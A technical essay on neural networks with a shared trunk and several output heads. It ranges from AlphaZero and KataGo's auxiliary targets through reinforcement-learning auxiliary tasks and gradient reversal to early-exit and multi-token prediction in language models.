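The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a shared trunk with one output branch per task as the traditional layout in computer vision. Game-playing programs also use this layout, and they make good test cases because researchers can compute many properties of a board position exactly and then look for them in the trunk.

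### Policy and value heads

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has one network with two heads. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version. Its input is an 8 × 8 × 119 grid that covers the current position and the seven before it. A trunk of 20 residual blocks turns this into 8 × 8 × 256, or 16,384, activations. The policy head uses these to compute 8 × 8 × 73 scores, one for each pair of starting square and type of move, and the value head uses them to compute a single number.

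Both outputs guide a search through possible continuations. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program with a similar design. At each step the search follows the move with the highest

$$V + 1.1\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $V$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P$ is the policy head's probability for it, $N$ is how often the search has tried it and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all moves together. After 100 tries, a move with $V = 0.6$, $P = 0.1$ and 30 tries scores 0.64. A move with $V = 0.5$, $P = 0.5$ and 20 tries scores 0.76, so the search follows that one next.

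The policy and value heads train on the same games but get very different amounts of feedback. The policy head learns to predict how often the search tried each move, so it gets a whole distribution from every searched position, while the value head gets one noisy result per game. The two tasks also conflict, because policy learning benefits from long searches and value learning from many quick games. KataGo therefore runs a long search on a random quarter of the moves, trains only on those positions and plays the other moves quickly.

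### KataGo's auxiliary targets

Wu trained the network to predict three more things: the opponent's reply, the final owner of each point on the board and the final score. The loss for the opponent's reply has a weight of 0.15. On a board of width $b$, the cross-entropy for each point's owner has a weight of $1.5/b^2$, so all the points together have a weight of 1.5, the same as the game result.

The score has two losses, each with a weight of 0.02. One is the cross-entropy for the exact score. The other sums the squared differences between the predicted and true cumulative distributions, so it grows with the distance from the right answer. If the true margin is 5 points, the second loss before weighting is 1 for a confident prediction of 6 and 10 for a confident prediction of 15.

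In Go, who owns each point determines the score, and the score determines the result. Wu argues that training the network to predict ownership and score gives it feedback on where it went wrong. If it loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't indicate which part of the board mattered, but the ownership loss is large in that corner.

In KataGo, the part of the value head that predicts the result first averages each channel over the board, so the gradient of its loss is identical at all 361 points of the trunk's output. The gradient differs between regions only in earlier layers of the trunk. By contrast, the ownership prediction for a point depends only on the trunk's output at that point, so the gradient of its loss reaches the trunk's output only there.

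To measure the effect, Wu retrained the system from scratch several times, leaving out a different component in each run of about two days. The complete version reached a rating of 1329 Elo. The version without the ownership and score targets reached 1139, and would lose to the complete version in about three games out of four. It also took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest slowdown among the six components tested. Removing the opponent's reply as a target lowered the rating to 1255 and lengthened training by a factor of 1.30. That target made little difference early in the run and more later.

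The factors are approximate, and the two-day runs were much shorter than KataGo's 19-day main run. The experiment also removed ownership and score together, so we can't separate their contributions. We also can't tell from it how much of the gain came from better feedback about regions and how much from regularization, both of which Wu proposes as reasons. Wu suggests more broadly that when a target is a sum or logical combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help.

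### What AlphaZero's trunk represents

AlphaZero has no such auxiliary targets, so any chess concept in its trunk developed because it helped to predict moves and results. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that human players use. They took some from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed another 116, such as forks, pins and features of pawn structure.

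They computed each concept for positions from 100,000 recorded games and fitted a linear probe after every block, at many points during a million training steps. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights kept most of them at zero, which limits overfitting when a layer has 16,384 activations. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2},$$

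where $c_m$ is the concept's value in test position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, the researchers fitted probes to the raw input and to random targets.

Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps on, and a second training run gave similar results. Stockfish's overall score was hard to predict early in training, but by 64,000 steps a probe after ten blocks had an $r^2$ above 0.75. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to predict throughout the trunk, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without any search.

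Some of the gradual increase with depth follows from the architecture. A 3×3 filter passes information only one square in each direction, so connecting a bishop to a piece seven squares away takes seven convolutions, and each block has two.

Other concepts, including threats and the balance of material, were easiest to predict from an early block and became much harder to predict after it. McGrath and colleagues interpret these as intermediate results that later blocks use but the heads don't need directly. This fits the idea that a trunk can discard information that no head needs. But as they note, the later blocks might instead encode the concepts nonlinearly, and the nonlinear layers in AlphaZero's heads could still decode them. A sparse probe would also predict a concept less accurately if it were spread over many activations.

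In all 12 positions where a probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its trunk has to represent the capture for the value head to use.

A separate regression predicted the value head's output from the concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Like the probes, this regression shows only a correlation.

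*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that have no human name. It kept those that another AI agent could learn, then turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

### How each head uses the trunk

A head's design affects where the trunk has to store information. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer with a policy head that scores a move from square $i$ to square $j$ as a scaled dot product,

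$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ computed from the trunk's activations at the two squares. This head needs information about each square at that square. The value head averages the activations over all 64 squares first, so it can use the location of a piece only if the trunk has already encoded it in the channels.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared a policy head of this kind with a dense one on a trunk of fixed size. This kind of head had about a tenth of the dense head's weights (50,048 instead of 483,680), and its cross-entropy was 0.030 nats lower. Using the saved weights to widen the trunk lowered cross-entropy by only another 0.002 nats. The uncertainty estimate covers variation between test positions but not between training runs, so the 0.002-nat gain could be due to chance.

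*Otter* (2026), a model that imitates human players, instead gives all its heads the same pooled vector of 256 numbers. Everything the policy head uses about individual squares has to fit into that vector. An auxiliary head predicts 141 properties of the move, including the type of piece and the squares it moves from and to, similar to how KataGo divides a game's result into parts.

Although the heads compute different things, their outputs should be consistent. If $p(m)$ is the policy's probability for move $m$ and $s_m$ is the position after it, the value of a position $s$ under the network's own play should satisfy

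$$v(s) = \sum_m p(m)\, v(s_m),$$

with every value from the same player's point of view. The training losses don't enforce this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compared the heads of a chess transformer on puzzles and found that they largely agree. The value head gave an average winning probability of 63.0 per cent in puzzles that the policy head solved, but only 21.6 per cent in a group where it missed the winning move. We can't conclude from this that the trunk failed to represent the win. Both heads trained on the same self-play games, so both may have learned to undervalue the same kinds of move.

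### Learning where the trunk should split

Designers can also let some tasks share more layers than others. Guo, Lee and Ulbricht (2020), in *Learning to Branch for Multi-Task Learning*, make the division itself trainable. At each possible split, several candidate layers each choose one layer from the previous stage as their input. A candidate chooses input $i$ with probability $\theta_i$. The forward pass uses a single random choice, but the backward pass replaces it with a smooth version,

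$$\tilde d_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log\theta_i + \epsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log\theta_k + \epsilon_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Gradients from the total loss can then adjust the probabilities. After training, each candidate keeps its most probable input, and the researchers retrain the resulting network from scratch.

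They first tested the method on artificial tasks with known relationships, and it grouped tasks built from the same function. They then used five tasks on photographs of rooms: labelling each pixel, estimating depth and surface direction, and detecting edges and keypoints. In all four networks they sampled, edges and keypoints split off from the other three tasks at either the last layer or the one before it.

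Guo and colleagues used *Network Dissection* (2017) to examine how the split affected the features. This method counts the units whose activity matches a labelled visual concept.

| Layer | Object and part detectors | Texture detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Last shared layer | 116 | 262 |
| Segmentation, depth and normals branch | 157 | 208 |
| Edge and keypoint branch | 118 | 253 |

The total number of detectors hardly changed, but in the first branch many more responded to objects and fewer to textures. Depth alone can't explain this, because the other branch is equally deep. After the split, a layer receives gradients only from its own branch's tasks, so layers in the first branch no longer have to preserve textures for edge detection. But the counts come from one network, and the report gives no variation between runs.

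The branched network beat an ordinary shared trunk on all five tasks, but it had 51 million weights and the shared trunk had 41 million. The figures for the shared trunk came from an earlier publication, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

### Auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning

KataGo's targets are an example of a wider practice in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. When rewards are rare, the main loss gives the trunk little to learn from, so designers add heads that predict other things. Early examples, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicted changes in pixels, depth or the next state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that such tasks can also act as regularizers and encourage exploration.

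Predicting a quantity can help an agent more than receiving it as an input. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a navigation experiment in which agents did significantly better when they had to predict depth than when they received a depth map as an extra input. The agents given the map already had the depth information, so the advantage of predicting it probably came from the prediction loss's effect on the trunk rather than from the information in the target.

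Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse this effect in a simplified model. The features of all states form a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state, and a head with weights $w$ predicts the values $\Phi w$, meaning the expected future rewards. Temporal difference learning moves each prediction towards the next reward plus the prediction for the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The features then change as

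$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P\Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^{\top},$$

where $R$ contains the expected rewards, $P$ the probabilities of moving between states and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the agent never finds a reward, $w$ can shrink to zero, and the features stop changing.

Now give the trunk a very large number of value heads with random, fixed weights. With no reward and a suitably scaled learning rate, the equation becomes

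$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi .$$

If a pattern over the states is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. Patterns that change slowly as the agent moves, such as one that indicates which room it is in, have eigenvalues near 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, after 10 units of time a pattern with $\lambda = 0.95$ retains 23 per cent of its size and one with $\lambda = 0.3$ retains 0.07 per cent. The features therefore come to reflect the layout of the environment even without rewards, but they all eventually shrink to zero.

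One remedy is to give each head its own random reward function to predict. The features then settle around $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$, where $Z$ is random. The inverse matrix multiplies the two patterns above by about 6.9 and 1.4, so slow patterns still dominate but the features don't collapse. The theory also implies that heads predicting values under several discount factors act, in this limit, like heads with the average discount factor, unless their initial weights lie in separate subspaces.

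Lyle and Rowland tested the remedy on Atari video games. As predicted, agents with random reward functions generally did well where rewards were rare, notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also did better than the theory predicted in games with frequent rewards, though learning was unstable in one of them. Preventing collapse may therefore not be the only benefit. The theoretical model assumes fixed head weights, and when the researchers trained those weights in a small grid world, the features developed differently.

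*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) examines which observations an auxiliary target forces the trunk to distinguish in networks that learn to predict their own next representation. The prediction loss alone allows a trivial solution, because a representation that never changes is perfectly predictable. In the experiment, images showed zero to eight objects, each action added or removed one, and the reward was 1 only at a particular count. Without an auxiliary task, the representations of all images collapsed into one cluster. Adding a head that predicted the reward produced nine clusters, one for each count, although the reward had only two values.

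The two losses together explain why the trunk distinguishes images by their number of objects. Suppose the rewarded count is 4. Images with three and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding an object gives a reward of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The trunk has to represent the two images differently to predict both the next representation and its reward. The paper's guarantee assumes perfect training. It prevents the network from merging observations that differ in this way, but doesn't require it to merge those that don't.

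### A head with a reversed gradient

An auxiliary head can also make the trunk lose a property. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer for networks that learn from labelled data of one kind, or domain, and then have to work on another. One head predicts the label and another predicts the domain. The reversal layer sits between the trunk and the domain head. It passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the trunk receives

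$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial h} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial h}.$$

The domain head still learns to recognize the domain, while the trunk is deliberately trained to make that harder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as a saddle point, where the domain head minimizes a loss that the trunk maximizes.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether this removes the property in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their networks read tweets and predicted either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The reversed head, called the adversary, predicted the author's race, gender or age group, with race labels inferred from language and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. After training, the researchers froze the trunk and trained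 a new classifier of the same design as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary training (%) | New classifier, reversed gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the first row, reversal removed some of the information about the attribute, but much less than the adversary's score implied. The adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, which would suggest that the attribute had gone, but a new classifier reached 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

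Larger adversaries, stronger reversal and groups of adversaries sometimes helped, but none removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries together reduced the 56.0 per cent to 54.8 per cent. With $\lambda = 5$, sentiment accuracy fell to 50 per cent, so the network could no longer do its main task.

Changes in the trunk during training could explain part of the gap. Suppose an attribute is +1 or −1, and the trunk passes it on unchanged at one step and with the opposite sign later. An adversary fitted to the first version is wrong every time on the second, yet a new classifier trained on the frozen trunk can be right every time. But Elazar and Goldberg also let the adversary train for a while before its gradient reached the trunk, and this brought no improvement, so the adversary's lag behind the trunk is unlikely to be the whole cause. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because new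 classifiers could recover the attributes even from the tweets used in the adversarial training.

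## Language models with extra prediction heads

Unlike the heads on a game-playing trunk, which predict different things about a position, extra heads in a language model usually have the same task as the main head, predicting the token at a certain place in the text. Designers attach them to earlier layers so that the model can produce a prediction sooner, or to the end of the trunk to predict later tokens.

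In an ordinary model, the last of $L$ transformer blocks leaves a vector $h_L$ in the residual stream at each position. The model rescales it with a normalization step $N$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W N(h_L)\big).$$

### Reading a prediction from every layer

The logit lens applies the same two operations to the stream after an earlier block $k$, which gives $p_k = \operatorname{softmax}(W N(h_k))$. It needs no training and turns each layer's activations into a ranking of possible next tokens. Each block $j$ adds a correction $r_j$, so

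$$h_L = h_k + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L} r_j ,$$

and the lens gives the prediction that would result if all the blocks after $k$ added nothing. It amounts to a zero ablation of the rest of the network, with the usual drawback that the output matrix learned to work with a different input.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the output matrix uses only the first, where a positive number means "yes" and a negative one "no". An early block writes the answer into the second coordinate, and the last block copies it into the first. The logit lens then gives "yes" and "no" 50 per cent each until the last block, although the stream has contained the answer since the early block.

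The tuned lens adds a fitted linear map and offset for each layer,

$$p_k = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W N(A_k h_k + b_k)\big),$$

and chooses $A_k$ and $b_k$ to bring $p_k$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model stays frozen. In the example, $A_k$ can learn to copy the second coordinate into the first, so the lens finds the answer early. The tuned lens is a probe whose target is the model's own output, mistakes included. Like other probes, it can also use information that the later blocks ignore.

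### Training early predictions to be usable

Instead of fitting a map to each layer, one can train the model until the logit lens works. This means adding a cross-entropy loss on $p_k$ at intermediate layers, with the same output matrix throughout. *LayerSkip* (2024) combines an early-exit loss with layer dropout, which skips blocks at random during training. The rate rises exponentially with depth, from zero at the first block to a chosen maximum at the last. One curve of this shape is

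$$p_l = p_{\max}\big(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\big), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1.$$

In a 32-block network with a maximum skip rate of 20 per cent, training skips a block halfway through about 9 per cent of the time. The output head therefore often has to predict without the corrections from some of the later blocks.

After training, the early layers can draft text for the full model to check, a form of speculative decoding. The early exit proposes several tokens one after another. The full model then processes all of them in a single pass and keeps them up to the first disagreement, where it supplies its own token. Take an exit after 8 of 32 blocks that drafts four tokens, at a total cost of one full pass, and a second full pass to check them. If the full model accepts each token with probability 0.8, a cycle produces

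$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 \approx 3.36$$

tokens on average, or 1.68 per full pass. With an acceptance probability of 0.5, it produces 0.97 per full pass, which is slower than ordinary generation. (The calculation ignores any work that the check can reuse from the draft.)

Checking keeps the early exit's errors out of the text, but it can't undo harm that the early losses did to the full model. In Kubaty and colleagues' image transformer, training the trunk alone first avoided most of that harm. The harm in a language model presumably also depends on the training schedule and the loss weights.

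After early-exit training, a poor logit-lens prediction at an early layer is more likely to mean that the early layers haven't computed the answer. In an ordinary model, it may only mean that the answer is in a format the logit lens can't decode. A good early prediction after this training is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the extra loss trained the early layers to produce it. It also doesn't show that the later blocks use the early answer, since they could recompute it from the rest of the stream. Testing whether they do would require changing the early answer and measuring the effect on the final one.

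### Several future tokens from one position

Multi-token prediction leaves the intermediate layers alone and adds targets at the end of the trunk. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, writes the loss for $K$ extra heads as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}^{(k)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\sum_t \log p_t^{(k)}(x_{t+k+1}),$$

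where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_t^{(k)}$ is the prediction of head $k$ from that position. With $K = 1$, the model predicts the next token and the one after it.

There are two common designs. Gloeckle and colleagues, whose 2024 work made the method popular, used parallel heads, each a transformer layer that takes the trunk's output and predicts a different token independently of the other heads. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, uses sequential modules, each of which takes the previous module's output and the next token in the text.

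The difference matters when the continuation is uncertain. Suppose a sentence can continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. At best, a parallel head can predict the second word by giving "York" and "Angeles" 50 per cent each. A sequential module receives the first word during training, so it can predict the second with near certainty. It should therefore require less lookahead from the trunk than a parallel head does.

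By 2026 the method was common in large models. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Accounts of DeepSeek-V3 differ on how far ahead it predicts. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one extra head, while *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports three tokens in total. One reason to keep the extra heads after training is that they can serve as drafters for speculative decoding. But DeepSeek has since replaced the method in V4.1-Flash with a drafter trained after the main model.

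### Gains and losses by model size

Small models tend to do worse with multi-token prediction. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* reports that even on text generation tasks, it helps only models above 1 to 3 billion parameters, and that results on standard language benchmarks are weak. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, also describe the benefit for smaller models as limited.

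Teoh trained models of four sizes on about 31.5 billion tokens each, with and without three sequential modules. The modules raised next-token perplexity on held-out text by 4.9 per cent at 167 million parameters and by 3.0 per cent at 1.2 billion. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell by 0.6 points in the smallest model and was practically unchanged in the largest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) also reports almost no difference in accuracy in separate experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent without extra heads and 58.7 per cent with one or two.

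The results were better for code. Teoh discarded the modules of the 1.2-billion-parameter model and trained the rest further on programs, using only the next-token loss. Given 64 attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, this model solved 67 problems, while a model that never had extra modules solved 64. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 47.7 to 48.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell from 24.8 to 23.2 per cent on the harder MATH-500.

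These comparisons hold the amount of training text constant but not the computation. The three modules increased the arithmetic per token by 26 per cent at the largest size, and an ordinary model could have used that extra computation to train on more text. Matching an ordinary model's accuracy on the same amount of text is therefore a small loss, unless the modules' use as drafters, which made generation about 1.7 times as fast, makes up for it.

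### What the extra gradient contains

Teoh traces part of the harm to one component of the extra heads' gradient. Let $p$ be the prediction of head $k$ at position $t$, and let $y$ be the one-hot vector for its target, the token at position $t+k+1$. Let $q$ be the next-token head's prediction of the same token, made at position $t+k$. The prediction $q$ is usually better than $p$ because it can use $k$ more tokens.

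If all heads share the output matrix $W$, the cross-entropy loss sends the gradient $W^\top(p-y)$ back to the extra head's activations. Adding and subtracting $q$ splits it into two parts:

$$W^\top(p-y) = \underbrace{W^\top(p-q)}_{g_{\text{KL}}} + \underbrace{W^\top(q-y)}_{g_{\text{res}}}.$$

The part $g_{\text{KL}}$ is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, with a stop-gradient on $q$. To check this, write the divergence as

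$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log q_c - \sum_c q_c \log p_c .$$

With $q$ held constant, only the last sum contributes to the gradient. It is a cross-entropy with $q$ as a soft label, so its gradient at the logits is $p - q$. This part pulls the extra head towards the model's own next-token distribution, as in the synergy losses between auxiliary classifiers. The residual $g_{\text{res}}$ is the next-token head's error, which the loss also propagates into the extra head's activations.

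An example with three possible tokens shows why the residual is noisy. Let $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and suppose $q$ is the true distribution.

| Token in the text | Probability | $p-q$ | $q-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| second | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| third | 0.1 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |

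The probability-weighted average of $q-y$ is zero, so the residual contains nothing to learn from. But its average squared length is 0.46, compared with 0.06 for $p-q$. Each training example pushes the trunk strongly in a direction that depends on which token occurred, and these pushes cancel only over many examples.

When $q$ is imperfect, the residual also contains a useful correction towards the data, so removing the residual biases the extra head towards the model's own errors. Teoh argues that this trade-off is better for larger models, because their next-token errors are smaller while the randomness of the text stays the same. The remaining gradient still has some noise, because $q$ depends on the particular $k$ tokens in between.

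To measure the noise, Teoh computed the gradients on 256 separate batches and divided the squared length of the average gradient by the variance around it. This ratio was 4.1 times lower for the residual than for $g_{\text{KL}}$ at 167 million parameters and 4.6 times lower at 1.2 billion. The residual still made up about 80 per cent of the extra heads' gradient in the trunk. In another test, a small step in the trunk's final activations raised the next-token loss when it followed the residual and lowered it when it followed $g_{\text{KL}}$. This suggests a gradient conflict as well as noise, although training updates the weights rather than the activations directly.

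### Keeping the residual out of the trunk

A program could remove the residual by computing both distributions and minimizing their divergence directly, but this requires storing large tables of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Teoh gets the same gradient in the trunk from the losses that training already computes. Let $h^{(k)}_t$ be the activations of extra head $k$ just before the output matrix, and $h_t$ those of the next-token head. Before computing the next-token loss, replace $h_t$ with

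$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \sum_{k} \Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(h^{(k)}_{t-k}\big) - h^{(k)}_{t-k}\Big],$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Each bracket equals zero, so the predictions and the loss don't change. In the backward pass, however, only the term without the stop-gradient counts, and it has a minus sign. The next-token loss therefore works as usual on $h_t$ and also sends $-g_{\text{res}}$ to the extra head. There it meets the ordinary gradient:

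$$(g_{\text{KL}} + g_{\text{res}}) - g_{\text{res}} = g_{\text{KL}}.$$

Only $g_{\text{KL}}$ continues into the extra head and the trunk. The derivation leaves out the loss weights; including them requires rescaling the brackets. The output matrix still trains on ordinary cross-entropy for all the heads. Teoh calls the method Soft-MTP.

The table compares next-token training, standard multi-token prediction and Soft-MTP. Perplexity is for next-token prediction on held-out text, and accuracy is the average over the eight benchmarks.

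| Parameters | Perplexity: next-token / standard / Soft-MTP | Accuracy (%): next-token / standard / Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 / 15.98 / 15.95 | 47.42 / 46.84 / 46.91 |
| 332 million | 13.07 / 13.60 / 13.55 | 50.79 / 50.38 / 50.46 |
| 689 million | 11.44 / 11.83 / 11.72 | 54.79 / 54.47 / 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 / 10.89 / 10.74 | 56.75 / 56.80 / 57.31 |

Removing the residual undid 4 per cent of the rise in perplexity in the smallest model and 47 per cent in the largest. This fits the argument about scale, but more than half of the rise remained at every size, so the residual can't be its only cause. The loss weight of 1.0 probably contributed too. In shorter runs of models with 332 million parameters, lower weights improved next-token prediction but worsened the extra heads' predictions. Soft-MTP had lower losses on both kinds of prediction than the standard method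 at every weight tested.

On HumanEval, the largest Soft-MTP model solved 72 of the 164 problems, five more than with standard multi-token prediction. Teoh chose the best sampling temperature for each model, which makes such a small difference less certain. When used as drafters, the Soft-MTP heads made generation only about 1.5 per cent faster than the standard heads did.

Minimizing the divergence directly gave nearly the same results at 1.2 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 10.74 and an average accuracy of 57.2 per cent. It did slightly better on mathematics and worse on code. The close agreement between two implementations of the same trunk gradient supports the account. Direct minimization was about 5.6 per cent slower than standard training and needed a fifth more memory.

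### What the trunk represents

A trunk may contain information about later tokens even without extra heads. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary language models hold a lot of this information. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026), Goel, Gagrani and colleagues obtained usable predictions from frozen models by appending an artificial token to the prompt. The artificial token's input vector is the average of the prompt's token vectors, and the output at its position is used as a guess at the token after next. With these guesses as drafts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced up to 26 per cent more tokens per second.

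In a smaller Llama model, Goel and colleagues compared the artificial token's activations with those of the real next token. Their cosine similarity in later layers reached about 0.45 when the full model accepted the guess and about 0.35 when it rejected it. But because the artificial token passes through every layer and can attend to the whole prompt, the model may compute the later token at the new position instead of reading it from activations at the last real token.

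Teoh and colleagues tested the trunk's activations with linear probes. They trained models on short children's stories, with and without multi-token prediction, then froze each model and fitted 20 probes to predict the tokens 1 to 20 places ahead. Probes on the models with extra heads were worse at predicting the next token, and their predictions got much worse with distance. The extra loss therefore did not help the trunk carry long-range information in a linearly readable form.

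These heads ran in parallel and each had a transformer layer, so they could decode information that a linear probe can't. As with strong auxiliary classifiers, training them does little to make that information easier to read from the trunk. Teoh and colleagues were also comparing the method with their own alternative, NextLat, which trains a small network to predict the trunk's next activations from its current ones and the next token. In their tests, NextLat preserved both short-range and long-range information better.

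Another of their experiments used turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection. The table also gives the effective rank of the activations, which is the exponential of the entropy of their normalized singular values. Two equally strong directions have an effective rank of 2, while two with normalized singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 1.4.

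| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places (%) | 97.0 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Valid routes despite random detours (%) | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

Multi-token prediction made the model much more robust to detours and reduced the rank by almost two thirds. But two routes to the same place did not lead to the same continuation more often, as they should have if the lower rank meant that the trunk had learned to represent the intersection itself.

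Effective rank is hard to interpret because it can fall when a network discards irrelevant variation or when it loses useful distinctions. Teoh and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of good compression, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, treat the falling rank of ordinary language models as degeneration. Zhang's group added an auxiliary loss that predicts the next token's activations in a shallow layer, which kept the rank higher and raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, by 5.7 points. Teoh's group measured the rank of the output matrix, combined with the scaling in the last normalization step, and found 496 for next-token training, 131 for standard multi-token prediction and 437 for Soft-MTP. The drop to 131 accompanied worse next-token prediction.

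### Performance and planning ahead

Predicting later tokens might teach a model to plan, that is, to take a later goal into account when it chooses the next token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this with star graphs, in which several paths lead out from one start node. The input lists all the connections and names a start and an end, and the model must write out the path between them. Only the first step involves a choice. During ordinary training, the text already contains the correct first node when the model predicts the second, so the model can follow the connections one by one without learning to choose the first node.

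On graphs with two paths of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, the same as picking a path at random. Training to predict one more token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples. The researchers used only the next-token head at run time for every model. The advantage remained but was usually smaller on binary trees, where every step involves a choice and the shortcut doesn't work.

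They also tested Countdown, which requires reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers, and 3-SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

| Tokens predicted per position | Countdown (%) | 3-SAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

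To explain the gains, Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer on a graph with two paths of three nodes. The prompt lists the connections in pairs and ends with the end node followed by the start node. The trained model finds the middle node by working backwards:

1. In the first layer, the last position attends to the one before it and picks up the end node. In the list of connections, the end node's position also attends to the one before it and picks up the middle node.
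2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the end node in the list and copies the middle node from there.

The head that predicts two tokens ahead is trained to predict the end node, which is always just before the last position of the prompt, so its gradient trains the first layer to attend one position back. With next-token training alone, the target is the middle node, which is never in that position, and the first layer's gradient has to pass through a second layer that initially averages over all positions. This gradient pushes the first layer's attention away from the previous position, where the solution requires it.

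The proof covers a simplified transformer whose extra head uses only the first layer's output. The head therefore resembles an auxiliary classifier on an early layer more than it resembles the extra heads in large models, which follow the whole trunk. The researchers based this restriction on the weights of a trained model and found similar attention patterns in an ordinary transformer with eight layers. Multi-token prediction is less reliable on harder graphs. With 200,000 examples and up to seven paths, only NextLat solved all three kinds of graph that Teoh and colleagues tested.

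A high score is good evidence of planning only if a model could not reach it without planning. The two-path graph meets this condition, because a model that ignored the end node could not do better than 50 per cent. HumanEval does not meet it, because a model can solve more programming problems through better features or more regularization in training, without representing any later line when it writes the first. Even on the star graph, success requires only that the first step depend on the goal, because the model can work out the remaining nodes when it reaches them.

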